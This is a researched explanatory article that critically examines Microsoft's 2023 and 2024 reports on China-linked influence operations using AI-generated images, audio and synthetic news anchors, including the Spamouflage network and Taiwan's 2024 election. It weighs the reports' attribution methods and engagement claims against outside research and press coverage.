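# Clint Watts and Microsoft's 2023 and 2024 reports on China's use of AI-generated content in influence operations

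## Who wrote the reports, and whom do they describe?

An influence operation is an organised effort, often covert, by a state or its agents to shape what people in another country think or do. In September 2023 and again in April 2024, Microsoft published a report on influence operations that it traced to China. Microsoft wrote that accounts with ties to the Chinese state had begun to post AI-generated images for American audiences, and that by the winter they were using AI for audio, video and memes around Taiwan's election of 13 January 2024. Analysts at the Microsoft Threat Analysis Center (MTAC), the company's team for tracking state-linked influence operations, wrote both reports. Clint Watts, MTAC's general manager, presented the findings to the public.

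Microsoft's *Sophistication, scope, and scale* (2023) is an 18-page survey of Chinese and North Korean activity, including hacking. Watts introduced it on 7 September 2023 in a post on Microsoft's policy blog. The sequel, Microsoft's *Same targets, new playbooks*, covers June 2023 to early 2024. Watts's post about it, dated 4 April 2024, was titled *China tests US voter fault lines and ramps AI content to boost its geopolitical interests*. Both reports end with forecasts, so Microsoft was warning about the 2024 elections as well as describing past activity.

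### Watts, Miburo and MTAC

Watts came to the subject from counter-terrorism. According to the Council of Europe's undated profile, *Clint Watts*, he has been a US Army infantry officer, an FBI special agent and executive officer of the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point. He has also consulted for the FBI and worked as an analyst for the US intelligence community. He testified to the Senate Intelligence Committee about Russian interference in the 2016 election, and in 2018 he published a book on hackers, terrorists and Russian propaganda. The profile gives his post as general manager of MTAC, but it is uncertain whether he still holds it in December 2026. No announcement of his departure has surfaced, but his last post on Microsoft's policy blog is dated 23 October 2024.

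Before joining Microsoft, Watts ran Miburo, a small company he had founded to detect foreign information campaigns and identify who was behind them. Microsoft (2022) announced on 14 June 2022 that it would buy the firm, and completed the purchase on 1 July. Mackie (2022), in *Microsoft Targets Foreign Cyberattacks with Miburo Acquisition*, called Miburo "government-connected". His team at Microsoft was also called the Digital Threat Analysis Center. The Milken Institute's *Clint Watts* uses that name, and the initials DTAC still appear in the team's papers.

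The analysts brought to Microsoft their work on Spamouflage, a large, long-running network of fake accounts linked to the Chinese state. Miburo published a six-part series on it in December 2021. That month, Conservative Daily News (2021) quoted Nick Monaco, one of the firm's researchers, who put the network at 2,009 accounts, about four fifths of them on Facebook. Monaco later became a principal analyst at MTAC. In *Gingham Typhoon’s Cyber Expansion Into the South Pacific* (2024), an episode of The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast, he referred listeners to Miburo's old blog for background. Three footnotes in the September 2023 report cite the same blog, so when Microsoft calls a Chinese tactic "well-documented", some of the documentation is its own team's work.

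### Spamouflage before generative AI

The name Spamouflage comes from Graphika, a company that analyses social networks. In *Cross-Platform Spam Network Targeted Hong Kong Protests*, Nimmo, Eib and Tamora (2019) described hijacked and fake accounts on YouTube, Twitter and Facebook that attacked the Hong Kong protesters. They judged the network prolific but low in impact. In *Spamouflage Breakout*, a later Graphika report, Nimmo, Hubert and Cheng sorted the network's output into five themes: the exiled businessman Guo Wengui, Hong Kong's democracy movement, Chinese achievements, American failures, and US-China rivalry. They also found a few personas that had reached people outside the network, some with the help of celebrities who amplified them.

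The accounts changed their message as the party line changed. Miburo's *Spamouflage's Ill Will* traces two years of their posts about COVID-19. In early 2020 they cheered on medical workers in Wuhan, and later that year they contrasted China's recovery with crowded hospitals in the United States. In 2021 they praised Chinese vaccines, then began repeating the claim that the US military had made the virus as a bioweapon at Fort Detrick, a claim that Chinese officials and state media were also promoting.

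Spamouflage relied on volume. One of its campaigns, which began in January 2022, targeted Safeguard Defenders, a Spanish organisation that had exposed Chinese police stations abroad. The campaign used more than 1,800 accounts and spread to languages such as Greek and Uyghur and to sites such as Rotten Tomatoes and Chess.com. Microsoft reported in April 2024 that Spamouflage as a whole operated on over 175 websites and in 58 languages. Monaco put the number of its accounts in the tens of thousands. Spamouflage has continued despite mass deletions. Meta removed nearly 9,000 accounts and pages in August 2023, yet DFRLab's *Two coordinated networks, one domestic, one foreign* (2026) describes a Spamouflage network active on the Facebook pages of Filipino activists.

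Mandiant, a security company, calls the network Dragonbridge, and Microsoft called it Storm-1376 in the April 2024 report. Microsoft has since renamed it Taizi Flood, a spelling that appears in the Falun Dafa Information Center's *Graphika Finds Evidence of Anti-Falun Gong, Shen Yun Disinformation Linked to China*. Monaco explained in October 2024 that "Storm" is a provisional label, and that an influence actor becomes a "Flood" once MTAC has enough evidence to connect it with a government.

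These counts of accounts, sites and languages don't measure influence. Assessing influence requires looking at reach, the number of real people who saw the content, and authentic engagement, the likes, comments and shares that came from real users rather than the operation's own accounts. Neither proves an effect, meaning a change in what people believe or how they vote.

Displayed counts can mislead even about engagement. Graphika's *Fake Accounts Quote Bram Stoker and Boost Pro-China Spam Network* describes a set of automated accounts, apparently for hire, that posted lines from *Dracula* and retweeted Spamouflage. Few of the surviving accounts had any followers, so the retweets probably reached no one. Microsoft's 2023 report describes a video calling on Taiwan's government to surrender to Beijing, which had 10,000 shares but only one comment. Microsoft's analysts took this imbalance as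 a sign of coordination. They also give a figure of 103 million followers for more than 230 Chinese state-media influencers, who are part of a separate and more open effort. That figure adds the influencers' audiences together, so a person who follows three of them is counted three times, and a follower need not have seen any given post.

MTAC's definition of impact leaves out persuasion. In Microsoft's *5 things you need to know about tracking today’s nation-state threats* (2025), the team defines impact by scale (how many people see the content), stakes (how sensitive the subject and the moment are) and stickiness (how long the content persists and how often people rework it). One can defend the omission by arguing that propaganda aims to change what people talk about. Jackson and Hendrix (2026) discuss this view in *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work*, along with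 a study in which Clemson University researchers followed fabricated Russian stories about Ukraine's president from social media into Google searches. But a rise in searches is evidence of attention, and someone who looks up a rumour may well end up disbelieving it.

### The Ministry of Public Security and the 912 group

The best public evidence about who might run such accounts comes from a criminal case. In April 2023 the US Justice Department charged 34 officers of China's Ministry of Public Security, the national police, with harassing US residents, as the Bloomberg reporter Margi Murphy wrote. Prosecutors described how a troll farm worked. The department said a unit called the 912 Special Working Group had created thousands of fake personas and used them to push propaganda against pro-democracy activists.

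The prosecutors did not name Spamouflage. Meta and several private researchers have connected it to the 912 group. An investigator who has followed the network since 2019 wrote in Lawfare, a national security publication, that it is "thought to be linked" to the group. Microsoft was about as cautious in September 2023, when it wrote of behaviour "similar" to the group's.

Microsoft made that comparison about sockpuppets, accounts under a false identity, that had impersonated American voters before the 2022 midterm elections. Monaco said in 2024 that the sockpuppets in the second report belong to a separate network from Spamouflage. The *Lawfare* investigator, however, treats a fake Trump supporter named Ben as a new Spamouflage tactic. One ministry may run several networks, or researchers may draw the boundaries between networks differently. The 912 case makes police involvement plausible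 but doesn't establish which accounts the police ran.

### How MTAC attributes an account

Attribution is a judgement about who is behind an operation, given with a stated degree of confidence. MTAC set out its procedure in Microsoft's *An attribution model for influence operations* (2023), which adapts a scheme by the researchers James Pamment and Victoria Smith. Analysts collect technical evidence (domain ownership, internet addresses), behavioural evidence (who posts when, and who shares whose posts) and contextual evidence (language, political content, who stands to benefit). Each kind of evidence may come from open sources or a company's private data, but MTAC excludes classified material.

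Suppose an analyst finds an account on X that argues about American politics in the voice of an ordinary voter. The September 2023 report lists the signs to look for:

1. Language history. Accounts in the network often posted in Mandarin at first and later switched.
2. Timing. They engaged with content from other China-aligned accounts immediately after posting.
3. The "seed and amplifier" pattern. A few accounts post original material, and others exist mainly to spread it.

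The analyst also considers any available technical traces and asks whether the content serves Beijing's interests. This last test is weak by itself because several governments often want the same thing, as Microsoft concedes, and one may disguise its campaign as another's. The analyst then rates confidence in the conclusion as high, moderate or low, and Microsoft does not offer any of these ratings as proof. High confidence means good information supports a solid judgement, which may still be wrong. Moderate confidence means the information is credible but lacks quality or corroboration, and low confidence means it is fragmentary or doubtful.

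Each sign has innocent explanations. A student who moves from Chengdu to Chicago, for example, may well post in Mandarin first and in English later. The timing test assumes that MTAC has identified the other accounts correctly, so one misidentified account could lead it to misidentify others. The case depends on the signs in combination, and Microsoft has not published how many it requires or how often the method is wrong.

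In one of the report's examples, an automated account that Microsoft had already attributed to the Chinese Communist Party uploaded a Black Lives Matter graphic. Seven hours later, an account posing as a conservative American voter uploaded the same graphic. If the automated account was the first to post it, as Microsoft says, the second account either found it there or drew on the same stock of images. A real conservative could have seen the graphic and reposted it, perhaps to mock it. That would be unlikely if the automated account had almost no followers, or if the two accounts had many pictures in common, but Microsoft gives neither figure. Even a strong match would only link the two accounts to each other. Linking the second account to the Chinese state also depends on Microsoft's earlier attribution of the automated account.

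Technical evidence can support a more confident attribution. Microsoft had high confidence that more than 50 Chinese-language news websites belonged to the party's United Front Work Department, which cultivates Chinese communities abroad. Many of the sites shared internet addresses and developers' comments in their code, and more than 30 used software from a subsidiary of the department's news agency. Microsoft had only moderate confidence in its attribution of the sockpuppets in the April 2024 report. Some of these accounts dated from 2012 or 2013 but had adopted their current personas in early 2023, which suggests that someone bought or repurposed them but does not show who. In the first report, Microsoft described the accounts that posted AI-generated images only as "suspected" Chinese assets, without stating a level of confidence.

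### What readers must take on trust

Most of MTAC's attributions use public data alone. Microsoft does not run Facebook, X, YouTube or TikTok, so it cannot see the login and registration records of these networks' accounts there unless those companies share them. It does have telemetry, the technical data that its own products and services collect, and the records of its past investigations. Its analysts found more of the news websites by querying Microsoft Defender Threat Intelligence, a commercial product, and Monaco has said that the analysts used in-house software to identify AI-generated pictures.

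Outsiders can do some of this work. In August 2026 analysts at the Washington think tank FDD (2026) linked a network resembling Spamouflage to China using clues that readers can weigh themselves: a TikTok account set to Chinese and a cartoon with simplified Chinese characters, the script used in mainland China. The September 2023 report includes screenshots and some archived links but no list of the accounts, so outsiders can't rerun the analysis or look for accounts that MTAC misjudged. They also can't check how Microsoft chose its examples.

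Microsoft also has a financial interest, because it sells security products to companies and governments. GeekWire's *Microsoft to acquire cyber threat analysis startup Miburo* described the purchase of Watts's firm as a boost to that business, and alarming reports about foreign states are good advertising for it. Microsoft sells AI too, which gives it a reason to be seen policing misuse and perhaps to play down the technology's harm. These interests conflict, and they do not explain everything the analysts wrote. The analysts reported that posts from the 1,800-account campaign against Safeguard Defenders rarely drew meaningful engagement from real users, and they called the network's work "rudimentary".

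## What did the reports find about AI-generated images aimed at Americans?

Microsoft's 18-page report of September 2023 covers the images in one paragraph. Microsoft wrote that since about March of that year, some "suspected" Chinese accounts on Western social media had used generative AI to make pictures. The pictures had features typical of diffusion models, which most popular image generators use, and real users were reposting them more often than the awkward visuals of earlier campaigns.

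Readers can inspect only one example. Axios' *China has started using AI in influence operations, Microsoft says* describes it as a picture of the Statue of Liberty holding a rifle as well as the torch, with the words "The Goddess of Violence" across it. The hand on the torch has more than five fingers. The Black Lives Matter graphic on the same page of the report is a doubtful second example, because CNN (2023) presented it as AI-made but Microsoft's caption does not label it that way.

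AI art with a political message was new for the Chinese networks, but the analysts did not write that the networks were using AI pictures for the first time, since they had long used AI-generated faces as profile photographs. The analysts also did not attribute these images to Spamouflage, which they named only in a footnote to a different passage, about bots that amplify the party's message.

Developers train a diffusion model on pictures to which they have added random noise. The model predicts the noise in each picture, and the training software adjusts the model's settings to reduce the error. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, guided by the user's written request. The models of early 2023 often drew hands badly, so an extra finger was decent evidence that a program had made a picture, though it did not indicate who had requested it.

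Clint Watts described the same material more boldly. In *China, North Korea pursue new targets while honing cyber capabilities*, the Microsoft blog post that introduced the report, he wrote that China had "honed a new capability" to generate images automatically. He left out the doubt about who ran the accounts and the word "some". "Capability" also suggests that China had built something, but the analysts did not identify the generator, and by March 2023 anyone could make such pictures with a public service like Midjourney. Watts did add that it "remains to be seen" how and when China would use the technology at scale.

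He also wrote that diffusion-powered generators "learn to improve" their images over time. This is wrong, or at best very loose. A model improves while its developers train it, and each picture gets clearer as the model removes noise from it, but ordinary use does not change the model. Operators could get better results by writing better requests, discarding failed images or switching to a newer model. They could also retrain a model on the pictures that drew the most likes, but Microsoft did not report that anyone had.

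### Did the images draw more engagement?

News stories most often repeated Microsoft's claim that the pictures had "already drawn higher levels of engagement from authentic social media users". Microsoft gave no figures to support this, as CNN pointed out at the time. The paragraph containing the claim has one footnote, which cites a newspaper article about AI-generated hands.

Without a baseline, the claim of higher engagement could describe a large change or a trivial one. If a typical cartoon from these accounts drew no reposts from strangers and a typical AI image drew three, engagement rose, but hardly anybody saw either. The cause is also uncertain. Microsoft reported other improvements in China's covert accounts, some of which were now run by real people who used stolen or invented identities and answered comments from Americans. Those accounts would probably get more reposts for cartoons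 too. Microsoft did not publish the comparison needed to credit the AI, between AI pictures and other pictures posted by the same accounts on similar subjects.

Reposts are also easy to fake. The surrender video, for example, had 10,000 shares but only one comment. That video was in Taiwanese, so it isn't direct evidence about images aimed at Americans, but the claim about AI images also rests partly on reposts. The analysts presumably excluded fake reposts before referring to "authentic" users, but they did not explain how.

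China's state-media influencers are real people, so their 103 million followers are unrelated to AI-generated images. They work for or with outlets such as China Radio International, present themselves as independent, and post mostly about daily life. Techy Rachel, for example, usually covers Chinese inventions, but she also denied that China's balloon over the United States had been spying. The analysts described the 103 million as a combined "following", but Watts called it 103 million "people" in his post, which ignores that one person can follow several influencers.

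The 1,800-account campaign against Safeguard Defenders lacked real engagement. In its heading for this part of the report, Microsoft says that Chinese operations "increase effective audience engagement", which can therefore be true of some operations at most.

Better numbers exist for the months before the AI images appeared. In October 2022, Twitter gave outside researchers posts from six networks of fake accounts that had discussed the US midterm elections. Three networks had technical links to China and three to Iran. DiResta, Cryst and colleagues (2022) found in *Assessing Inauthentic Networks Commenting on the US Midterms* that 84% of the tweets (592,333 of 705,864) had no likes.

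That total combines the two countries, and the researchers did not say how many of the unliked tweets came from each, but their counts for each network allow a minimum to be calculated for China. The China-linked networks posted 566,043 tweets and the Iran-linked ones 139,821. Even if none of the Iran-linked tweets received a like, at least 452,512 of the China-linked tweets, or just under 80%, received none either. This percentage somewhat overstates how poorly the networks did, because the totals include retweets, and a like on a retweet normally goes to the original author.

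A few efforts were also more successful than the averages suggest. One China-linked network of 22 accounts, most of them posing as Trump supporters, collected 486,189 likes. Three of its tweets got more than 10,000 likes each, and its most popular persona, Super Ultra Bella, had 26,473 followers. Chinese sockpuppets could therefore sometimes find an American audience before the date Microsoft gives for the first AI images, which is another reason to compare engagement with those images against a baseline.

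Another network consisted of three supposed Floridians. Microsoft cites Meta's report on the same network's Facebook accounts as part of its evidence that Chinese accounts impersonated voters before the midterms. On Twitter, the three posted 396 tweets, none of which got more than 78 likes. One of them asked activists in Tallahassee how to join an abortion-rights rally and, when they answered, gave a business trip as an excuse for not going.

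DiResta (2026), in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research is Good Again*, uses the midterm figures to argue that evidence of effort is not evidence of impact. Outsiders could count the likes because Twitter had handed over the tweets. They couldn't do the same for the AI images because Microsoft did not list the accounts that posted them. Microsoft's own assessment had become more cautious by April 2024, when its analysts wrote that Chinese campaigns had met with "varying levels of resonance" and that no single formula consistently drew an audience.

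### The Maui fires and the Kentucky derailment

In the April 2024 report, Microsoft attributed AI images to Spamouflage by name. After wildfires struck Maui, Hawaii, in August 2023, the network claimed that the US government had started them to test a "weather weapon". The posts appeared in at least 31 languages on dozens of websites and platforms, often with AI-generated pictures of burning coastal roads and houses. Nick Monaco, the MTAC analyst, told The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast that the network had spread tens of thousands of messages.

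Other researchers found the campaign independently. Recorded Future, a security company, reported it first. NewsGuard, which rates news websites, identified 85 accounts on 14 platforms that posted nearly identical text, all attributing the claim to MI6, the British foreign intelligence service. According to VOA's *China Boosts Anti-US Conspiracy Theory About Maui Fire*, NewsGuard found that the claim had circulated in Chinese at least two days before it appeared in any other language, which is good evidence that its authors spoke Chinese. But NewsGuard's *Pro-China influence operation claims US military started Maui fires* does not attribute the campaign to the Chinese state, because its researchers could not determine whether the government was directly involved.

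The evidence about the images comes from Microsoft. Its footnote on them cites a New York Times story, reprinted in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser as *China sows disinformation about Maui fires using new techniques*, but the story itself relied on Microsoft for that part. It quoted the company's finding that the images "appear to be exclusively used" by Chinese accounts in the campaign and did not seem to exist elsewhere online. This helps with attribution, but it also suggests that the images had little reach, since some copies should have turned up on Americans' accounts if many Americans had shared them.

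Americans were not the obvious audience, since the 31 languages included Igbo, Odia and Guarani, and one of the AI images accompanied a Reddit post in Dutch. The Times reported early indications that few users had engaged with the most outlandish claims. Michigan Public (2023) reported that NewsGuard judged the Chinese operation quite small, and that researchers worried more about domestic sources. One congressman, Russell Fry of South Carolina, had amplified baseless allegations of a government cover-up on Newsmax.

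Watts told the Times, "This would be Russia in 2015", meaning that China was building covert accounts for later use, as Russia had before the 2016 election. He was guessing at China's purpose, and the comparison fits the sockpuppets better than the posts in Dutch and Igbo, which seem poorly suited to preparing for an American election.

The Kentucky case may not have involved AI. In November 2023 a train carrying molten sulphur derailed in Rockcastle County. About a week later Spamouflage began suggesting that the US government had caused the accident and was "deliberately hiding something", and some of its messages recalled conspiracy theories about 9/11 and Pearl Harbor. Microsoft's analysts mentioned no AI content in their account of this campaign. Yet Watts put the derailment first in a list of subjects on which China had used AI-generated content in the accompanying Microsoft blog post,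 *China tests US voter fault lines and ramps AI content*. MTAC may have had AI pictures of the derailment that it didn't print, but the published evidence doesn't support Watts's description of the campaign.

### Were the sockpuppets polling voters?

The sockpuppets on X, which Monaco treats as a separate network from Spamouflage, posed as patriotic Americans. They posted about drugs, immigration and race, sometimes with AI-enhanced pictures, and often ended with a question. One complained that a border bill gave $75 billion to Ukraine and Israel and only $20 billion to America's border, then asked, "What's your reaction?" Another blamed the Biden administration for the loss of an $80 million fighter jet and asked what readers thought.

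Microsoft's analysts had moderate confidence that the Chinese Communist Party ran these accounts. They thought the operators might be asking questions to get more engagement or to learn how Americans see their politics. The opening of Watts's post omits the confidence level and the engagement motive. "China is using fake social media accounts to poll voters", he wrote, to sow division and possibly influence the presidential election. He later wrote that the questions "could be" a way to gather intelligence, but then that they indicated "a deliberate effort" to find out which voters held which positions.

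Monaco later made a reasonable case for the polling theory on The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast. He argued that Chinese operators understood American society less well than the Russians had in 2016 and might learn from the answers what to say. He added that both motives could be at work. But the only people who reply to a sockpuppet are those who happen to see the post, and Beijing can read proper opinion polls for free. Ordinary accounts also ask for reactions when they want replies. Accounts in one of the Iran-linked networks of 2022 asked Americans whether marijuana should be legal in every state, which DiResta and colleagues thought was perhaps a bid for engagement. Engagement is the simpler explanation here too. The polling theory would look stronger if the sockpuppets' later posts had changed in response to the answers, but Microsoft reported no such change.

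In Nextgov/FCW's *China-backed operatives used fake social profiles to gauge US political division* (2024), a Microsoft spokesperson said the sockpuppets had a moderate impact on engagement, with real accounts sharing their posts or mentioning their handles. Some sockpuppets had doubled or tripled their followers, who already numbered in the thousands, since Microsoft first detected them. This was the closest Microsoft came to a measurement for its American cases. It can't show that AI helped, because the accounts used AI pictures only some of the time. Accounts can also gain followers by agreeing to follow each other, as several of the 2022 networks had done.

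### How the press carried the claims

Journalists often followed Watts's posts more closely than the reports. In September 2023, The Business Standard's *China suspected of using AI on social media to sway US voters*, a Reuters story, opened by saying that Microsoft believed China controlled a network of fake accounts that used AI to influence American voters. CyberScoop's *China turns to AI in hopes of creating viral online propaganda* attributed the images to "hacking groups", although Microsoft had written that it had not seen China combine hacking with influence operations. The same article presented the influencers' 103 million followers and the AI images as if they were part of the same success.

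Some coverage of the polling claim in April 2024 also dropped its qualifications. Hong Kong Free Press carried an agency story that quoted Watts's opening sentence as part of the report but left out the moderate confidence level and the engagement motive. It kept his statement that there was little evidence the operations had swayed opinions. The Wall Street Journal's *China Is Targeting U.S. Voters and Taiwan With AI-Powered Disinformation* called the tactics among the first to tie generative AI directly to a covert state operation against foreign voters. Nextgov/FCW quoted both motives but then described intelligence-gathering as the likely one.

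Bloomberg's reporters were more sceptical. In a story the Bangkok Post ran as *Pro-China accounts using AI to inflame US opinion*, they warned that it was unclear whether AI had meaningfully increased the campaigns' reach or power. But they too blurred a distinction by extending Microsoft's "moderate confidence" from the sockpuppets to the accounts behind the Maui posts.

The Chinese embassy in Washington rejected both reports. Its spokesman, Liu Pengyu, told CNN in 2023 that such accusations were "full of prejudice and malicious speculation", and told Nextgov/FCW in 2024 that the new report was "in itself disinformation". He did not dispute any particular account or picture in either statement.

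## What did the April 2024 report find around Taiwan's election?

Taiwan held presidential and legislative elections on 13 January 2024. President Tsai Ing-wen of the Democratic Progressive Party (DPP) had served the maximum two terms, and her vice-president, Lai Ching-te (William Lai), ran to succeed her. His opponents were Hou You-yi of the Kuomintang (KMT), which favours closer ties with Beijing, and Ko Wen-je of the smaller Taiwan People's Party (TPP). Lai was the candidate Beijing liked least, according to DFRLab's *Targeting Taiwan* (2024). He won with just over 40% of the vote.

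Terry Gou, the founder of the electronics manufacturer Foxconn, had also joined the race as an independent, but he withdrew on 24 November 2023 with less than 10% support in the polls. Taiwan News (2024) reported that many people expected him to back Hou or Ko. He endorsed nobody, which made it possible for others to fabricate an endorsement.

Microsoft's April 2024 report covered the election in about two pages, including pictures. It described AI audio of Gou, AI news anchors and memes about Lai, and included a timeline of AI content from the campaign. Not all of this content came from Spamouflage. According to the timeline's caption, the network "amplified several" of the items and created content in "at least two campaigns" (the web version omits "at least"). The caption does not identify the two, but they may have been the Gou audio, which Microsoft wrote that Spamouflage "posted", and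 the anchors, which it "made use of". Microsoft wrote that the network only "promoted" the memes, and Rappler, a Philippine news site that carried the timeline, also described them as something the network amplified. Microsoft added that other actors linked to the Chinese Communist Party were using AI content by the winter, but did not name them.

### The Gou letter and the Gou audio

The Gou episode began without AI, with an open letter in his name dated 9 January that urged voters to support a presidential ticket. Wu, Lin and Chung's *Gou's office says it could take legal action over letter* identified the ticket as Hou and his running mate, Jaw Shaw-kong. By 11 January people were sharing the letter widely on social media and messaging apps. That day Gou's spokesperson denied that it had come from his office, as the Taiwan FactCheck Center's *【假借冠名】網傳「台灣阿銘的公開信」?* (2024) records. The Center,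 a non-profit, also asked someone who knew Gou's writing, who thought the letter's classical Chinese was too formal for him.

John Hsuan, the honorary vice-chairman of a Taiwanese chipmaker, told reporters on 11 January that the letter had passed through his hands. According to Taiwan News, he said he had helped draft it with friends, without consulting Gou, assuming it expressed what Gou wanted to say. Gou's office called this untrue and considered taking him to court. Microsoft's account of the letter leaves Hsuan out, although the fact-check it cites includes his statement. Also on 11 January, a member of the KMT's Central Standing Committee claimed that Gou had told her privately in November that he could not support Ko. People in Taiwan therefore had their own reasons to say that Gou backed Hou. Microsoft did not attribute the letter to China, but someone who reads about it only in a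 passage on Chinese influence operations will probably assume that China forged it.

The audio followed on election day. Microsoft wrote that Spamouflage had posted clips in which Gou's voice endorsed "another candidate", and that the letter had endorsed "the same candidate". Microsoft did not name the candidate, but the letter backed Hou, so the audio presumably did too. The operators may have seen the letter in the news and copied the idea, much as they had exploited the Maui fires.

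Voice-cloning software learns the pitch, timbre and rhythm of a person's speech from recordings and then reads out any text in that voice. Gou had been a public figure for years, so recordings were easy to find. Microsoft called the audio "suspected" and then "likely" AI, on the grounds that Gou had made no such statement. That is a good reason to call the recording fake, but it doesn't establish that it was made with AI. An impressionist could have recorded it, or an editor could have spliced old speeches. A forensic test might have settled this, but Microsoft did not mention one. It was less guarded about who had posted the clips, naming Spamouflage without a confidence level or any supporting evidence.

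According to the report, YouTube removed the videos "quickly", before they reached "a significant number of users". Clint Watts wrote "a wider audience" in his Microsoft blog post. Neither gives a view count, the number of videos or how long they stayed online. Although Google owns YouTube, *Google disrupted over 10,000 instances of DRAGONBRIDGE activity in Q1 2024* (Butler, 2024) describes Spamouflage's election campaign without mentioning Gou. Microsoft's few sentences and screenshot are therefore the main public evidence for the best-known item in the report.

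### News anchors and the "Secret History"

An AI news anchor is a synthetic presenter. The customer picks a presenter and types a script, and the software generates the speech and matching lip movements. Microsoft wrote that Spamouflage had used these anchors since at least February 2023 and had recently made more of them, but did not say how many.

Microsoft cites Graphika's February 2023 report on the anchors, *Deepfake It Till You Make It*. The network probably started earlier, because Butler dates Graphika's discovery to 2022. The presenters looked lifelike, but the rest of the videos was Spamouflage's usual mix of stock pictures, borrowed news footage and robotic English voice-overs.

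In the Taiwan campaign, the anchors mainly read from "The Secret History of Tsai Ing-wen", a 318-page document that falsely accused the outgoing president of corruption and promiscuity. Microsoft's main text never names the document, although a footnote cites a newspaper story about it. Five days after the vote, the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank, published a much fuller account, *As Taiwan voted, Beijing spammed AI avatars, faked paternity tests* (2024). Someone had uploaded the document to Zenodo, a repository for research data. From 2 January, accounts linked to Spamouflage flooded X, Facebook, Reddit, WeChat and TikTok with posts about it and sent the link to prominent Chinese-language commentators.

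A book of that length is an odd choice for a smear campaign on social media, and Tim Niven of Doublethink Lab, a Taiwanese research group, pointed out that nobody would read it. GIJN's *Lessons from Taiwan's Resistance to an Election Disinformation Wave* (2024) recounts that researchers concluded the book was a script for AI videos and a source the presenters could pretend to quote. Operators could feed the text to the software a passage at a time.

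ASPI counted at least 490 YouTube videos about the document between 4 and 10 January, before YouTube suspended the channels. Butler wrote of "thousands of videos and comments" and called the campaign the network's largest use of generative AI so far. These figures are compatible because Google could see all of YouTube and also counted comments. Some presenters looked real at first glance, while others were plainly computer animations. Newsweek Japan's *China is posting fake videos of president* repeats a description of the hosts as including newscasters, foreigners and Santa Claus.

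Microsoft linked the anchors to CapCut, a video-editing app from ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. The footnote leads to a *Taipei Times* story of 11 January, which relied on an unnamed national security official. ASPI cited the same newspaper for a narrower point, that the makers had edited some of the videos with CapCut. It then found two other tools:

- D-ID, an American service, appears to have supplied the presenter in at least one video. Only paying subscribers could use that presenter, so the company may hold a record of who did.
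- Weta365, an app from the Chinese company Mobvoi, appears to have generated another. Mobvoi's website showed Chinese police using the app for training videos, and ASPI thought this might imply deeper cooperation with the security services. A company can sell training software to the police without helping them with propaganda, however.

Using these tools doesn't identify the operator, since people all over the world edit videos with CapCut. Microsoft's analysts also noticed that a presenter in Spamouflage's videos blaming the United States and India for unrest in Myanmar had appeared in one of the group's campaigns aimed at Taiwan. The shared face would be strong evidence if the operators had designed it themselves, but it is weak evidence if the presenter is a stock character that any customer can choose.

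Google reached the same conclusion as ASPI, which makes the case for Spamouflage stronger than it would be from the tools alone, because Google can see account data that outsiders can't. ASPI based its conclusion partly on the document's metadata, which pointed to WPS, a Chinese word processor that few people outside the mainland use. Accounts that attacked Lai and his running mate had also joined earlier Spamouflage campaigns, including those against Guo Wengui and the virologist Yan Limeng. ASPI also noted that these accounts tended to post between 9am and 9pm Beijing time, but Taipei is in the same time zone, so a Taiwanese troll would keep the same hours.

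It is less clear which part of the Chinese state was responsible. Daily Maverick's *China may be behind fake videos of Taiwan’s leader, report says* (2024) reports that the official in the *Taipei Times* story saw the traits of an operation by the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence agency. ASPI, like Meta before it, connected Spamouflage with law enforcement. Both could be partly right. ASPI mentions an intelligence memo about a December 2023 meeting at which the Propaganda Department, the Ministry of State Security, the defence ministry and the Taiwan Affairs Office coordinated their efforts. Microsoft described the actor only as linked to the party and did not discuss the disagreement.

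### The countdown memes and the Canadian videos

In December 2023 Spamouflage promoted a series of AI-generated memes that counted down the days until voters could remove the DPP from power. Some accused Lai of embezzling money from a national infrastructure programme. Microsoft said the memes were AI-generated, this time without "suspected" or "likely", but did not explain how its analysts knew or say who had created them.

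The memes' captions were in simplified characters. Taiwan uses traditional ones, so the author was probably from the mainland, although Singapore and Malaysia also use simplified characters. Using them to address Taiwanese voters was careless. The memes may have been meant partly for Chinese speakers elsewhere, or the operators may have cared more about output than about passing as Taiwanese.

ASPI saw Spamouflage accounts push similar accusations at the time. Most often, they claimed that Lai and his running mate, Hsiao Bi-khim, had secretly agreed to buy NT$2 trillion (about US$65 billion) of American weapons in return for help in the election. ASPI found no authoritative report of such a deal. The attacks increased sharply after the KMT and TPP failed to agree on a joint ticket in November, which had been the opposition's best chance of uniting the vote against Lai.

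Microsoft also described a case unrelated to any election. Altered videos showed a Chinese dissident in Canada making inflammatory remarks about the Canadian government, as part of a campaign that also harassed members of parliament on their social media accounts. Canada's government had disclosed the campaign in October 2023 and called it "probable" Spamouflage activity. Unlike the anchors and memes, the videos impersonated a real person, as the Gou audio did. Microsoft's image of the dissident comes from separate videos, which were about religion and which its analysts thought were unrelated in content.

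### What Taiwan's fact-checkers saw

On 25 December 2023, less than three weeks before the vote, Li wrote in *Seeing is not believing*, a Taiwan FactCheck Center analysis, that most false audio and video still came from older methods, such as photoshopping a document or putting an old clip in a new context. One misleading video about rigged vote-counting had already circulated in previous elections. Li described AI fakes as "relatively few" but gave no totals for either kind. Microsoft's readers could easily come away thinking that AI content dominated the false claims in the campaign.

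The balance may have changed after the December analysis. *Seeing is not believing (part II)* (Li, 2024) describes several new AI videos from the final month, and the "Secret History" videos also appeared after that analysis. In one of the new videos, a voice very like Lai's called him "immoral Lai" and listed scandals in the DPP. The Center sent the recording to forensic experts and concluded that the voice was synthetic. Microsoft's account of the Gou audio mentions no such forensic check. Another video dubbed an endorsement of Lai into a 2022 television interview in which the American congressman Rob Wittman had discussed Ukraine. The dubbed voice did not sound like Wittman's, but few Taiwanese viewers knew what he sounded like.

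The Center also examined a video in which an AI presenter claimed that Lai had children with mistresses. It found 101 accounts that had posted, shared or commented on the video, 98 of which had published their first posts between September and December 2022. Almost none of the 98 had posted anything else. This is good evidence that someone created the accounts in bulk, but it doesn't show that the person was in China, and Li did not claim that it did. *Rappler*'s account of Microsoft's timeline includes a video of an AI actor "revealing" Lai's illegitimate children, which Spamouflage amplified. If that is the same video, Microsoft and the Center examined the same campaign, and its author is still unknown.

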